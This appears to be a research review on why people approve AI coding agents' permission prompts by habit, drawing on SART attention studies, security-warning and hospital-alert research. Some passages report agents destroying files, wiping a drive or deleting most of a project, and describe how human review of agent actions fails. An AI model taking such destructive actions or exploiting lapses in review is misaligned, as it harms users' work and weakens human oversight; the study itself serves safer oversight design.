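In the original experiment, SART errors correlated at just under .3 with scores on the Cognitive Failures Questionnaire. Later results were mixed. Smilek and colleagues supported the link in 2010, when they combined earlier results and added an experiment of their own. But Wallace, Kass and Stanny found no significant correlation in 2002, according to Bedi, and neither did Whyte and colleagues in 2006.

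*Measuring sustained attention after traumatic brain injury*, by Whyte and colleagues, is the more troubling failure because it also tested whether the SART separates patients from healthy people. Relatives and others close to the 34 patients reported clearly more everyday lapses than those close to the 35 controls, so there was a real difference to detect. Yet the patients made only slightly more SART errors, and that difference could have been due to chance. The result was the same when the researchers excluded participants with invalid-looking scores or counted only each person's first attempt. By contrast, Bedi cites a 2005 study by Chan in which people with mild brain injuries did significantly worse than controls.

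Goodhew and Edwards (2024), in *A meta-analysis on the relationship between subjective cognitive failures*, combined 18 results from 1,448 people, including those of Robertson, Smilek, Wallace and Whyte. The average correlation between SART errors and self-reported slips was .19, with a plausible range of .09 to .28. Tests of working memory, inhibition and task-switching correlated more weakly with these slips, at .06 or .07 after the researchers removed outliers. For the SART, they found no sign that journals favoured positive results.

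A correlation of .19 accounts for less than 4 per cent of the differences between people. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56 per cent of people who make more SART errors than average would also report more slips than average, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

A study of 35 people would have only about a one in five chance of finding an effect this small statistically significant, and raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 215 people, so some studies would be expected to miss it. But chance does not explain all the disagreement, because the 18 results varied more than sampling error would produce. The true correlation seems to be near zero in some groups and above .3 in others, and nobody has established why. *Probing sustained attention and fatigue across the lifespan* describes the support from larger and more varied samples as limited.

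The questionnaire may be part of the problem. It covers many kinds of slip, such as leaving important letters unanswered or losing one's temper, and few of them involve a habitual response that the person should have withheld. It also depends on people noticing and remembering their slips. According to *A Nomothetic Span Approach to the Construct Validation of Sustained Attention Consistency*, such questionnaires correlate at about .15 with performance on attention tests and about .20 with reports of off-task thought during those tests. The correlation with off-task thought may arise because people who consider themselves absent-minded say so in both the questionnaire and the thought reports. But the answers reflect more than self-image, since Goodhew and Edwards cite evidence that people who report more slips have more accidents at work and on the road.

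Goodhew and Edwards also note that people with more everyday slips do worse at visual searches in which the target is rarely present, such as checking a long series of images that are nearly all harmless. This connection may matter more for approvals. They suggest that both this search and the SART lead people to expect the common outcome, and that people prone to slips find it harder to depart from that expectation.

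### Taking speed out of the score

Some of the differences in SART scores come from how fast people choose to respond. Seli, Jonker and colleagues (2013) argue in *Enhancing SART Validity by Statistically Controlling Speed-Accuracy Trade-Offs* that speed systematically affects the error count, which researchers had treated as lapses of attention plus random noise.

Their earlier data show how large this effect can be. They had told 30 students to be fast and accurate, as usual, and another 30 to be slow and accurate. The first group pressed after 351 milliseconds on average and made errors on 45 per cent of no-go trials, while the second took 438 milliseconds and made errors on 32 per cent. Once the researchers adjusted for response time, the difference in errors was no longer significant. They also compared the usual task with one in which 48 students heard the digits instead of seeing them.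 The students were slower and made fewer errors with spoken digits, and the difference in speed could again account for the difference in errors.

Correcting for speed can also reveal a link that raw scores hide. In a new experiment, 108 students did a long SART and a second test in which they pressed a key in time with a tone every 1.3 seconds. Earlier work had found that people's timing becomes more uneven when their minds wander. Raw SART errors hardly correlated with unevenness (.13, not significant), and neither did SART response times (.09). But errors and response times had a strong correlation with each other of -.77. (The paper prints this figure without the minus sign, but its other results make sense only with it.)

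The correction removes from the error score whatever response time can predict, then correlates the remainder with unevenness:

corrected correlation = (*r*(E,U) - *r*(T,U) × *r*(E,T)) / √(1 - *r*(E,T)²)

E stands for errors, T for response time and U for unevenness. With the students' results, this gives (.13 + .09 × .77) / √(1 - .77²), or about .31, a statistically significant correlation. So among students who pressed at the same speed, those who made more SART errors also tended to keep time less well.

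The correlation grows because inattentive people's slowness had partly hidden the effect of their inattention. Inattentive people make more errors, but they may also respond late now and then, which raises their average response time, and slower people generally make fewer errors.

The errors therefore still seem to reflect something about attention after the correction for speed, but there are two reasons for caution. First, if inattention itself makes people speed up, as Robertson and colleagues believed, the correction removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Second, both tests involve pressing a key on a regular beat, so someone with a loose sense of rhythm might do badly on both. In Hawkins and colleagues' race model, a looser rhythm produces more early presses.

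The tone test is also a laboratory task. Goodhew and Edwards's average comes mostly from simple correlations that don't correct for response speed. If speed is unrelated to everyday slips, it would have weakened the correlation, and the true figure may be higher than .19. But if people who rush through the SART also rush through daily life, correcting for speed would remove a useful part of the score.

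### Shooting at friends

In the SART, pressing the key for a 3 has no meaning or consequences. In *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task*, Wilson, Head and Helton (2013) replaced the key with the trigger of an infrared gun to see whether people still make the error when the response represents something serious. Thirteen students stood in a hallway facing a doorway about six metres away. Every four seconds, a masked research assistant carrying a similar gun stepped into view for a second and a half. The students were supposed to fire if the assistant's cap faced backwards, which marked an enemy, but not if it faced forwards, which marked a friend.

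The students did one version in which 89 per cent of the appearances were enemies, matching the SART, and another in which 11 per cent were. They repeated both versions with digits on a screen, still responding by pulling the trigger. The table shows how often they fired when they should have held back.

| | 89% go trials | 11% go trials |
|---|---|---|
| Digits on a screen | 55% | 2% |
| People in a doorway | 33% | 1% |

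The students who fired sooner shot more friends (response time and errors correlated at -.64), just as those who responded sooner to digits made more errors (-.78). Even with four seconds per trial, they shot one friend in three. They made fewer errors than with digits, perhaps because the digit task allowed only 1.15 seconds per trial, but the two tasks also differed in many other ways.

The assistant still appeared at regular intervals in the same place. Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Friendly Fire and the Proportion of Friends to Foes*, removed both features by having students search several rooms on one floor of a building. Nine people waited there with guns raised, and only those wearing hats were foes. Each aimed at the student for one second before firing. The students made four circuits of the floor with each of three proportions of foes (11, 50 and 89 per cent).

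Participants shot friends about as rarely when 50 per cent of the people were foes as when 11 per cent were, but did so more often when 89 per cent were. The researchers therefore suspected a threshold, though Bedi's larger experiment later gave no particular reason to believe in one.

The researchers analysed only seven students. When foes were most common, each student met only about four friends in 36 encounters, so a single wrong shot changed that student's error rate by about 25 percentage points. The result is still useful because the students were walking from room to room and could hardly have been firing in a regular rhythm. They did not finish the circuits any faster when foes were common, and they reported concentrating more. This kind of error may therefore require neither a regular rhythm nor a wandering mind, although the one-second limit still put the students under considerable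 pressure.

*Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (Wilson, Head and colleagues, 2015), a journal article that reports both experiments, proposes using the SART to indicate how likely a given soldier is to shoot a friend and to identify environments where the risk is high. The experiments support the second use much better than the first, because the researchers varied the environment and found a large effect. To support the first, they would need to show that the people who make the most errors with digits also shoot the most friends. The 2013 paper does not report that comparison, and 13 people would have been too few to settle the question.

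### Soldiers in a simulator

Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues (2025), in *Examining cognition in action*, made the comparison with 356 active-duty US soldiers from 45 squads. The soldiers did a SART in which about 5 per cent of trials were no-go. In a separate session, they carried a realistic imitation rifle in a simulator that projected life-size figures around them. In one drill, each figure appeared for one second, and the soldiers were supposed to shoot the 25 who pointed a weapon at them but not the five who were unarmed.

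The soldiers fired at unarmed figures 29 per cent of the time in the first of two studies and 22 per cent in the second. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, at least in the first study, where they gave an average rating of 6.1 out of 7 to the statement that they had paid full attention.

Soldiers with better SART scores spared more of the unarmed figures. The correlation was .22 in the first study (92 soldiers) and .17 in the second (200 soldiers). The combined estimate was .18, with a plausible range of .07 to .30. The second correlation was no longer significant when the researchers compared the soldiers' rank order, which is arguably better for a score that can take only six values.

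Five unarmed figures are very few for measuring a soldier's tendency to make mistakes. If every soldier had been equally likely to fire at each of them, chance alone would have given the scores a standard deviation of 20.3 percentage points in the first study and 18.6 in the second. The actual values were 20.5 and 18.7. The scores therefore barely distinguished careful soldiers from careless ones, and no test could have predicted them well. The underlying link might be much stronger than .18, but only a longer drill could show whether it is.

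It is also unclear what explains the link. The SART score combined wrong presses with missed go trials and was not corrected for speed. It also predicted results about equally well (.24 and .18) in a quite different drill, where soldiers memorised a face and an object, then had to find and shoot them in the right order among six moving distractors. That drill did not train soldiers to fire at nearly everything they saw, so the SART may have measured a general ability to concentrate, or a willingness to try hard on tests, more than a tendency to respond out of habit.

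### Ranking people or recreating the conditions

A task can recreate the conditions in which most people slip but still be poor at ranking them by how prone they are to slip. If almost anyone will fire at a friend after a long series of enemies, small differences in attention between people may matter less than the series.

SART scores correlate weakly but consistently with slips outside the laboratory. The average correlations with everyday slips and with soldiers' mistakes are nearly the same, and neither is likely to be due to chance. SART scores are fairly stable from one week to the next, so much of the weakness probably comes from the other measures and from the influence of pace. Better measures might strengthen the correlation, but for now an employer who used the SART to choose people to review an AI agent's requests would do only slightly better than by choosing at random.

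The conditions have a far larger effect. The same 13 students went from shooting 1 per cent of friends to 33 per cent when enemies became common. The experimenters set the proportions of friends and enemies, so the change in proportions almost certainly caused the increase. The samples were small and made up of untrained students, but the soldiers also made many such errors in a drill where 83 per cent of the figures were armed.

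However, all of these simulations kept two features of the SART. People had about a second to respond, and they could tell at a glance, from a cap, a hat or a weapon, whether they should. The results are good evidence that people make the error with a trigger as well as a key, even when the mistake represents killing someone. They don't show whether rarely having to hold back would by itself cause as many errors when people can take as long as they like to decide, as users usually can with an approval prompt.

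## How do people come to approve prompts by habit?

When people keep seeing the same kind of prompt and nothing bad happens after they approve it, they look at it less and approve it more readily. In experiments, most people miss an important change in a dialog they have already dismissed many times. In a three-week study, students increasingly installed phone apps that asked for permissions researchers had told them to refuse. Users of AI agents approve nearly every request, and paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts. Habit probably explains part of this, but tiredness, trust, hurry or hard-to-understand prompts might too, and few studies separate these causes.

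### Looking less and clicking anyway

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two effects that repetition can have. Habituation is a fall in attention to something that keeps appearing without consequence. It is involuntary, occurs throughout the animal kingdom and requires no action. A habit is a learned response to a cue that forms when someone often responds to the cue in the same way with a satisfactory result.

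Habituation and habit can both contribute to the same click. A user who has habituated to a prompt may not notice that it names a different folder this time, and then approve it out of habit. But a person can also habituate to a notice they never click on, or click out of habit and realise a moment later that the prompt looked odd. Most studies record only whether people responded to a risk or a change, so they cannot show whether habituation or habit was responsible.

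People begin to habituate to security warnings almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time someone saw a warning and kept falling after that.

People may also respond out of habit to a prompt they have never seen if it looks like others they have accepted. Böhme and Köpsell (*Trained to accept?*, 2010) tested 12 versions of a consent request on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version looked like a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. People were less likely to consent when the wording was polite or the buttons presented the choice as voluntary. The researchers used response times and whether people consulted the online help to separate considered answers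 from unthinking ones.

Böhme and Köpsell suggest that people had grown used to dialogs that leave them no real choice, and accepted anything that looked similar. But some of them may have been acting sensibly. Refusing a licence agreement usually means going without the program, so someone who wants it has little to gain from reading the terms.

### When the text of a familiar dialog changes

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested whether people notice a change in a dialog they have learned to dismiss. They recruited 872 people online and asked them to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. For the first two and a half minutes, only "yes" worked, and a line of text showed how many dialogs the person had dismissed. For most groups, the text then changed to an instruction to press "no" to finish the study early, and the "no"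 button began to work.

Only 14 per cent of people with an ordinary dialog pressed "no" the first time the instruction appeared. About 60 per cent never did, although the instruction stayed in every dialog until their time ran out and eventually switched to capital letters.

Other groups saw designs meant to draw attention to the text. Some of these also kept people from pressing "yes" until they had waited or done something with the text.

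| Design of the dialog | Pressed "no" the first time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14% |
| Text in yellow on black | 15% |
| Moving highlight, then a short wait | 59% |
| Moving highlight, with text that appeared gradually | 56% |
| Moving the pointer across the text | 58% |
| Moving highlight, and moving the pointer across the text | 44% |
| Retyping the text | 74% |

Every design that delayed people helped a great deal, while bright colours made almost no difference. The benefit of delay may be somewhat exaggerated, because people annoyed by a slow dialog had more reason to try the "no" button. People with an ordinary dialog also had little reason to read it, because the text had been useless up to then and the researchers had asked them to answer as many dialogs as possible.

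The slower designs allowed only about 22 repetitions before the change, far fewer than the ordinary dialog did. The researchers therefore gave another group the ordinary dialog but changed the text after 22 repetitions. Only 13 per cent of this group responded the first time, so the effect of repetition seems to have nearly reached its limit by then.

Everyone in the experiment had seen many repetitions, so it could not show how well people would have done with few. A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), added groups that saw fewer. With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change by about two-thirds. This is good evidence that repetition itself makes people miss a change. Repetition also weakened some of the slower designs, but not the two that required people to interact with the text that changed.

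These designs slowed people down even when nothing was wrong. In the 2013 experiment, people at first took 37 seconds to move the pointer across the text, because they had to learn how. With practice they needed less than five seconds, but that still added three or four seconds to every dialog.

Two earlier experiments in *Your Attention Please* were more realistic, but each person saw only one dialog. Participants thought they were reviewing online games. The third game's website, which the researchers secretly ran, prompted them to install software, and some participants saw "Miicr0s0ft" listed as the publisher. The designs that delayed people reduced the share who chose the less safe option by up to half.

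In the second of these experiments, 573 people saw a game request permission to use files on their computer. Only the design that made people retype the text had a statistically significant effect. That result depended on excluding people who had agreed to the request and could say afterwards that it was for access to all their files. A bad approval therefore doesn't always mean the person failed to read the request.

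### Fewer refusals over three weeks

Vance and colleagues studied repetition that was less extreme than five minutes of constant clicking and spread over days and weeks. In their first experiment, they tracked the eyes and scanned the brains of 15 people who saw 40 security warnings several times a day for five days. On average, people's eyes stopped at 9.1 points on a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the five days.

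In their second experiment, 102 students used an app store that the researchers had set up but described as independent. Each weekday for three weeks, the students installed three apps on their own phones and rated them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on this rule, and they knew they could lose course credit if they broke it too often.

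At first, the students refused 87 per cent of the apps that asked for one of these permissions. By the end of the three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55 per cent, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance refused 76 per cent.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so the warnings can hardly have worn them out. But they may have decided that the rule didn't matter much after they installed a forbidden app and nothing bad happened. Changing how a warning looked slowed the decline, even though it didn't make the apps safer or refusing easier. Falling attention therefore probably explains a good part of the decline, though even the students with changing warnings became less careful.

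More than a third of these warnings contained a forbidden permission, and the students had just learned which permissions to look for. An ordinary user has neither advantage, so might become careless sooner.

However, Akhawe and Felt (2013) reported from a large field study of web browsers that many users heeded certain security warnings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as evidence that how a browser presents a warning affects what people do.

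People also seem to be more careful when they have something to lose. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Schechter and colleagues, in which people did a banking task while signs that the website was unsafe became increasingly obvious. Two-thirds of those who were playing a role ignored every sign, compared with one-third of those using their own passwords. Experiments with pretend risks may therefore make people look more careless than they are.

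### Doctors and alerts

Hospital software shows doctors alerts about problems such as harmful drugs or overdue checks, and doctors override most of them. In *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, Baysari and colleagues (2017) proposed that overriding becomes a habit, triggered by cues in the surroundings with little conscious intention. Researchers had usually taken a high override rate as a sign that the alerts were not useful. Baysari and colleagues argued that this assumes doctors read the alerts and judge them irrelevant, which is unlikely when they have too many to deal with. They based their proposal on observing and interviewing doctors, and called for research into how common such habits are.

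In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) studied 20 months of records from a hospital campus in Singapore for a single alert, which asked doctors to consider whether a patient with a long-term urinary catheter still needed it. The alert appeared 66,049 times to 1,152 doctors, who dismissed it 91 per cent of the time. They dismissed 73 per cent of all the alerts in under three seconds and 13 per cent in under one. On average, a doctor spent 5.9 seconds on the alert the first time and 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time.

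To estimate how strong each doctor's habit was, the researchers used a simple learning rule:

H(new) = H + α(*a* - H)

H is the strength of the habit, which starts at zero. The value of *a* is 1 if the doctor dismisses the alert and 0 if they act on it, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. With an α of 0.1, ten dismissals in a row would raise H to 0.65. Acting on the next alert would then lower it only to 0.59, so one careful response does little to weaken an established habit.

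When H was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a doctor would dismiss the next alert were 64 to 81 per cent higher, depending on α. The researchers compared each doctor's responses with the same doctor's responses at other times, so the result doesn't merely show that some doctors dismiss more alerts than others.

But H is a summary of what a doctor did recently, and people can repeat an action for reasons other than habit. A doctor might dismiss many alerts during a hectic week, or because a patient plainly needed the catheter. The researchers adjusted for many features of the doctors' work and patients, but they could not tell from the records what a doctor was thinking.

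The speed of the dismissals is also hard to interpret. The alert returned every time a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason to keep it. Each doctor saw it about eight times per patient on average. By the eighth time, a doctor could know what it said and dismiss it within a second without reading it, but might have considered it earlier.

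Doctors do not seem to respond to every alert in the same way. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of an emergency department, found that doctors overrode 57 per cent of medication alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69 per cent for the least severely ill. Either they were reading some of the alerts, or they took more care in general with very sick patients.

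*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* followed one hospital for 18 months and found that override rates rose more among doctors who received more alerts. A habit would produce this pattern, but so would having too little time to read every alert.

### What does a high approval rate show?

The 97 per cent approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is similarly ambiguous, as is the earlier figure of 93 per cent in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic suggests that a rate this high means many users must be clicking by reflex. But it also accepts that most requests are probably safe and routine, and a careful reader would approve those too.

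Suppose ten requests in 10,000 are harmful. One user refuses all ten, and also refuses 290 harmless requests because they want the work done differently. This user approves 97.0 per cent of requests. Another user refuses the same 290 but approves all ten harmful requests, for an approval rate of 97.1 per cent. The overall rate is therefore almost useless for judging whether a user would stop a harmful request, which is what the prompts are for.

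Medical researchers have dealt with this by checking whether doctors were right to override the alerts. Wang and colleagues give an estimate that doctors in the United States overrode 57.6 million alerts in 2014, and that about 5.5 million of those overrides, roughly one in ten, were wrong. Healthcare Dive reported on a study of a hospital with nearly 800 beds, which found that 40 per cent of overrides were inappropriate. The share varied greatly with the kind of alert. Doctors were mostly right to override warnings about duplicate drugs, but mostly wrong to override those about drugs unsuited to a patient's age or kidney function.

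Users also treat different requests from an agent differently. Anthropic reports that they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. But a routine command may give them less to object to than a plan does, so the gap does not prove that they read plans and ignore commands.

The rates also exclude requests that users never see. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have turned off permission prompts at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. If the least patient users have stopped answering prompts, the approval rate may describe a more careful group than Claude Code's users as a whole. However, removing routine requests should also mean that a larger share of the remaining ones deserve refusal.

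### Planting a dangerous command

A better test is to show people a request they should refuse. For one such study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They did coding work in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

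Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with people becoming less attentive with each harmless prompt. However, people who approve quickly may get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been more careless from the start.

The decline also explains only a small part of the failure, because even early in a session about five in six testers approved the command. Some may already have had the habit from years of dismissing prompts. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment that held none of their own work. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. Still,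 so many testers approved the command that it would be surprising if ordinary users reliably caught such requests.

Salerno and colleagues describe a separate experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

### Reports of agents damaging files

Public reports of real accidents rarely show what the user was thinking, so they offer little direct evidence of habitual approval. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Some described damage, such as an agent wiping an entire drive, and others described weaknesses that had not yet caused any. The researchers judged that problems with user review contributed to what went wrong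 in 105 of the reports.

Few, if any, of these 105 are clear cases of a habitual approval click. In 80, the user had set the agent to act without asking, so there was no prompt to approve. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Six reports must fall into both groups. The researchers had no separate category for someone who clicked through a clear prompt without reading it. Such cases may be hard to identify, since people who report an accident may not remember the click or want to admit to it.

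The 80 cases may still have begun with too many prompts. Zhong and colleagues argue that users turn prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of them in a session. One user disabled an agent's protection against deleting files so that it could clear up some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Users make a decision like this deliberately, but it continues to allow actions that they never considered.

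### Other reasons for approving without reading

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners why they approve requests from agents. They interviewed 18 people, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handled requests.

| How they handled permission requests | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
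| Read them carefully | 48% |
| Skimmed them | 34% |
| Checked which file the request named | 32% |
| Checked the command or title | 25% |
| Approved by default | 21% |

People may overestimate how carefully they read requests. Nearly half of these respondents said they read them carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers stopped a dangerous command. The groups and circumstances differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The respondents were also volunteers and may have had stronger views about permissions than most users.

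About a third of the respondents said that familiarity had made them less careful. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but similar requests kept coming and, they said, "I stopped caring". This is the closest the survey comes to describing a habit. But someone who has seen hundreds of harmless requests also has some evidence that the next one will be harmless, so an observer can't easily tell whether they approve it out of habit or because they have concluded that it is safe.

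**Fatigue** is the usual explanation for careless approval. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees found it exhausting to read and answer every request. Anthropic uses "approval fatigue" to mean that people stop paying close attention over time, which could result from either tiredness or habit. Someone who is only tired should read carefully again after a rest, but a habit would persist. In Vance and colleagues' app store, students became less careful over three weeks, even though they saw only a few warnings a day, which looks much more like habit or habituation than tiredness. A developer who has answered 200 prompts in an afternoon might be affected by tiredness, habit and habituation together.

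Trust can be a reason to approve prompts without reading them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or the company behind it, and 82 per cent said so if the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment. A user who approves everything because the agent can only damage a disposable copy of the project is judging the situation rather than each request. That user should become more careful if the agent moves to the real project, whereas someone approving out of habit might not notice the change.

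Users have little reason to read a prompt they cannot understand. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but the file could contain any instructions, and the prompt doesn't show them. Other prompts display a long line of code that few people could interpret quickly. A person may read such a request carefully and still approve something harmful, so a bad approval is poor evidence of habit unless the danger was visible in the prompt.

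**Pressure to finish** also makes people approve without much thought. In interviews by Salerno and colleagues, one person said they often do this when rushing to deliver something. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Such people know they are taking a risk and would presumably read more if they had more time or if refusing a request did not hold up the work.

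About 77 per cent of respondents also said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater control of the computer, and 64 per cent said the same of unexpected requests. To do this, they must notice what kind of request has arrived before deciding how much of it to read. Purely habitual approval would not involve this check, but the check will not protect them from a harmful request that looks routine.

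Approving prompts for these reasons can become a habit. A developer might approve requests unread to meet a deadline, find that nothing goes wrong, and keep doing it after the deadline. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against programs that learn from past approvals which actions a user wants to allow. If the user had stopped reading the prompts, such a program would treat their habit as a preference and stop showing them.

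## Do measures that reduce errors in the task also reduce careless approval?

Some measures reduce both. People make fewer SART errors when they respond more slowly, and enforced waits make people more careful with dialogs. People also make fewer errors when the habitual response is right less often. This may explain why typing a patient's details prevents more mistakes in hospitals than clicking to confirm them. But slowing down improves almost any decision, so a shared remedy is only weak evidence that SART errors and careless approvals have a shared cause. Designers have also proposed new ways for people to approve an AI agent's actions, but few seem to have been tested.

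### Slower responses, fewer errors

The simplest way to slow people down is to ask them to. Seli (2012), in *Slow and Steady Improves Accuracy in Attention Tasks*, gave 60 students a long SART of 630 digits. Half received the usual instructions, and half were told to take their time and make as few errors as possible. The second group pressed after about 460 milliseconds, compared with 350 for the first, and made commission errors on 25 per cent of no-go trials, compared with 45 per cent.

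People can interpret "slowly" differently, so Seli set the pace with a tone in an experiment with 200 students. One group did the ordinary task. Three other groups heard a tone 400, 600 or 800 milliseconds after each digit and pressed in time with it, unless the digit was a 3. A new digit appeared every 1.6 seconds for everyone, which gave the slowest group time to respond.

The 600-millisecond group made fewer errors than the students who heard no tone, and the 800-millisecond group made errors on only about 6 per cent of no-go trials. The result was much the same when another 92 students did either the ordinary task or the 800-millisecond version. The 400-millisecond group pressed slightly faster than the students without a tone and made no fewer errors. The tone therefore seems to have helped only when it slowed people down.

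Seli estimates that errors fell by roughly 40 per cent for every 100 milliseconds that responses slowed. At that rate, a person who makes errors on 45 per cent of no-go trials would make them on 27 per cent after slowing by 100 milliseconds, and on 16 per cent after slowing by 200.

When Bedi and colleagues made people wait 450 milliseconds before pressing, people still wrongly pressed for about a quarter of the 3s. Seli's results suggest that a longer wait might have prevented many of those errors too. However, the digits in Seli's experiment stayed on the screen five times as long and came at a slower pace, so the two experiments are not closely comparable.

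### Waiting and typing in dialogs

Most approval prompts have no time limit, so a designer who wants people to slow down has to enforce a wait. Some of the best evidence on enforced waits comes from hospitals, where doctors sometimes order a drug or test for the wrong patient. These mistakes affect at most about two orders in 1,000, making them much rarer than the 3s in the SART.

Five emergency departments in New York City added a dialog that asked doctors to confirm the patient's identity at the start of each ordering session and prevented them from continuing for 2.5 seconds. According to NEJM Journal Watch, wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (2015) reports that this 30 per cent reduction was still about 25 per cent after two years. Doctors had seen the dialog many times by then, so an enforced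 check can apparently stay mostly effective despite repetition. But the study compared the same departments before and after the change, and other changes over the two years could have affected the result. The dialog also combined a wait with a request for confirmation, so it is unclear how much the wait contributed.

*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and Schechter, 2013) reported a randomised trial that compared two kinds of confirmation with no check. Some doctors saw the patient's name, gender and age, and clicked once to confirm them. Others had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could continue. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, typing the details reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 41 per cent, while the single click, which is more like an ordinary approval prompt, reduced them by only 16 per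 cent.

Another hospital got a similar result from asking for the patient's initials and year of birth. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that near-miss wrong-patient orders fell by 35 per cent over eight weeks.

These hospital studies counted an error when a doctor cancelled an order and soon placed it for a different patient. According to Columbia University, researchers phoned doctors about such cases and found that 76 per cent were real mistakes. But the count misses errors that no doctor noticed. Doctors also know which patient they have in mind, so they only need to compare that person with the one on the screen. Someone supervising an agent may not know as clearly what the next command should be.

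The checks delayed doctors who weren't making a mistake. Doctors spent an average of 4.2 seconds at the dialog with the enforced wait, which added only about two minutes to a shift. But preventing one error took 1.5 hours of doctors' time, spread over roughly 1,300 dialogs. Typing added about six seconds to each session at first, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, but only four for doctors who knew the system well.

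A prompt may not always be necessary. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined more than 2.5 million orders and found fewer wrong-patient errors when the record displayed a photograph of the patient. The photograph required no extra action from the doctor. The study was observational, so patients with photographs may have differed from those without.

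Waits and required actions also help people avoid fraudulent links. In *Restricting the Link*, Petelka, Berens and colleagues asked 1,320 people to check the links in 15 emails. For most groups, warnings appeared on four of the emails, three fraudulent and one harmless. Some people had to wait between two and five seconds before they could follow a suspicious link. Others could follow it only by clicking the true address shown in the warning. Having to click the true address reduced clicks on fraudulent links more than waiting did, and combining the two measures reduced them most.

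People also became less likely to follow the harmless link, so some of the benefit may have come from general caution rather than a better ability to tell good links from bad ones. Similarly, a wait in the SART mainly changes response bias. Each person saw only four warnings, so the experiment could not show whether the benefit would last over months of use.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found that requiring people to interact with the changed text in the dialogs they tested still helped after many repetitions. Their designs delayed only the riskier option in the security dialogs, so people could refuse or close the dialog at once. An approval prompt could similarly delay only the approve option, which would make refusing the quickest way to dismiss it.

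### Two keys instead of one

Another way to reduce errors is to make the habitual response wrong more often. In a set of experiments with 80 students, Bedi compared the ordinary SART with a version that used two mouse buttons. People pressed one button for digits below 5, the other for digits above 5, and neither for 5. In every version, one trial in nine was a no-go trial.

Bedi expected the second button to help because, in Peebles and Bothell's model, people press without checking as long as this seldom fails. With only one button, someone who pressed it for every digit in a run of 225 would be wrong on the 25 no-go digits. With two equally common buttons, someone who pressed the same one every time would also be wrong on half of the 200 go digits. The table gives this calculation for each version, assuming the person always presses the more common button, alongside the commission errors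 that people actually made.

| | Blind pressing fails on | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 25 of 225 trials (11%) | 45% |
| Two buttons, used 90% and 10% of the time | 25 + 20 = 45 trials (20%) | 29% |
| Two buttons, used 70% and 30% of the time | 25 + 60 = 85 trials (38%) | 18% |
| Two buttons, used equally | 25 + 100 = 125 trials (56%) | 19% |

Errors fell as pressing one button without checking became less successful, but they were no lower when both buttons were correct equally often than when one was correct 70 per cent of the time. Bedi suggests that pressing a button without checking seems worthwhile only if it is right more than about 70 per cent of the time. If so, people in both of these versions were already checking most digits, and their remaining errors had other causes.

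People also pressed more slowly, averaging 514 milliseconds when they used the buttons equally, compared with 351 in the ordinary task. By Seli's estimate, slowing down that much would reduce an error rate of 45 per cent to between 19 and 20 per cent, which is almost exactly what happened. The estimate comes from other students doing a slower task, so the close match is partly luck. Even so, the second button may help mainly by making people take longer. Bedi and colleagues, who published these experiments in 2024, attributed the fall in errors to a change in response bias, in which people were less ready to press when they could not predict which button they would need.

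The second button also introduced a new kind of error. When both buttons were needed equally often, people pressed the wrong one for 5.7 per cent of go digits, or about 11 times per run, but made only six or seven fewer commission errors, so they made more mistakes in total. The second button would still be worthwhile if pressing for a 5 were much worse than pressing the wrong button, as approving a harmful request is usually worse than mislabelling a harmless one.

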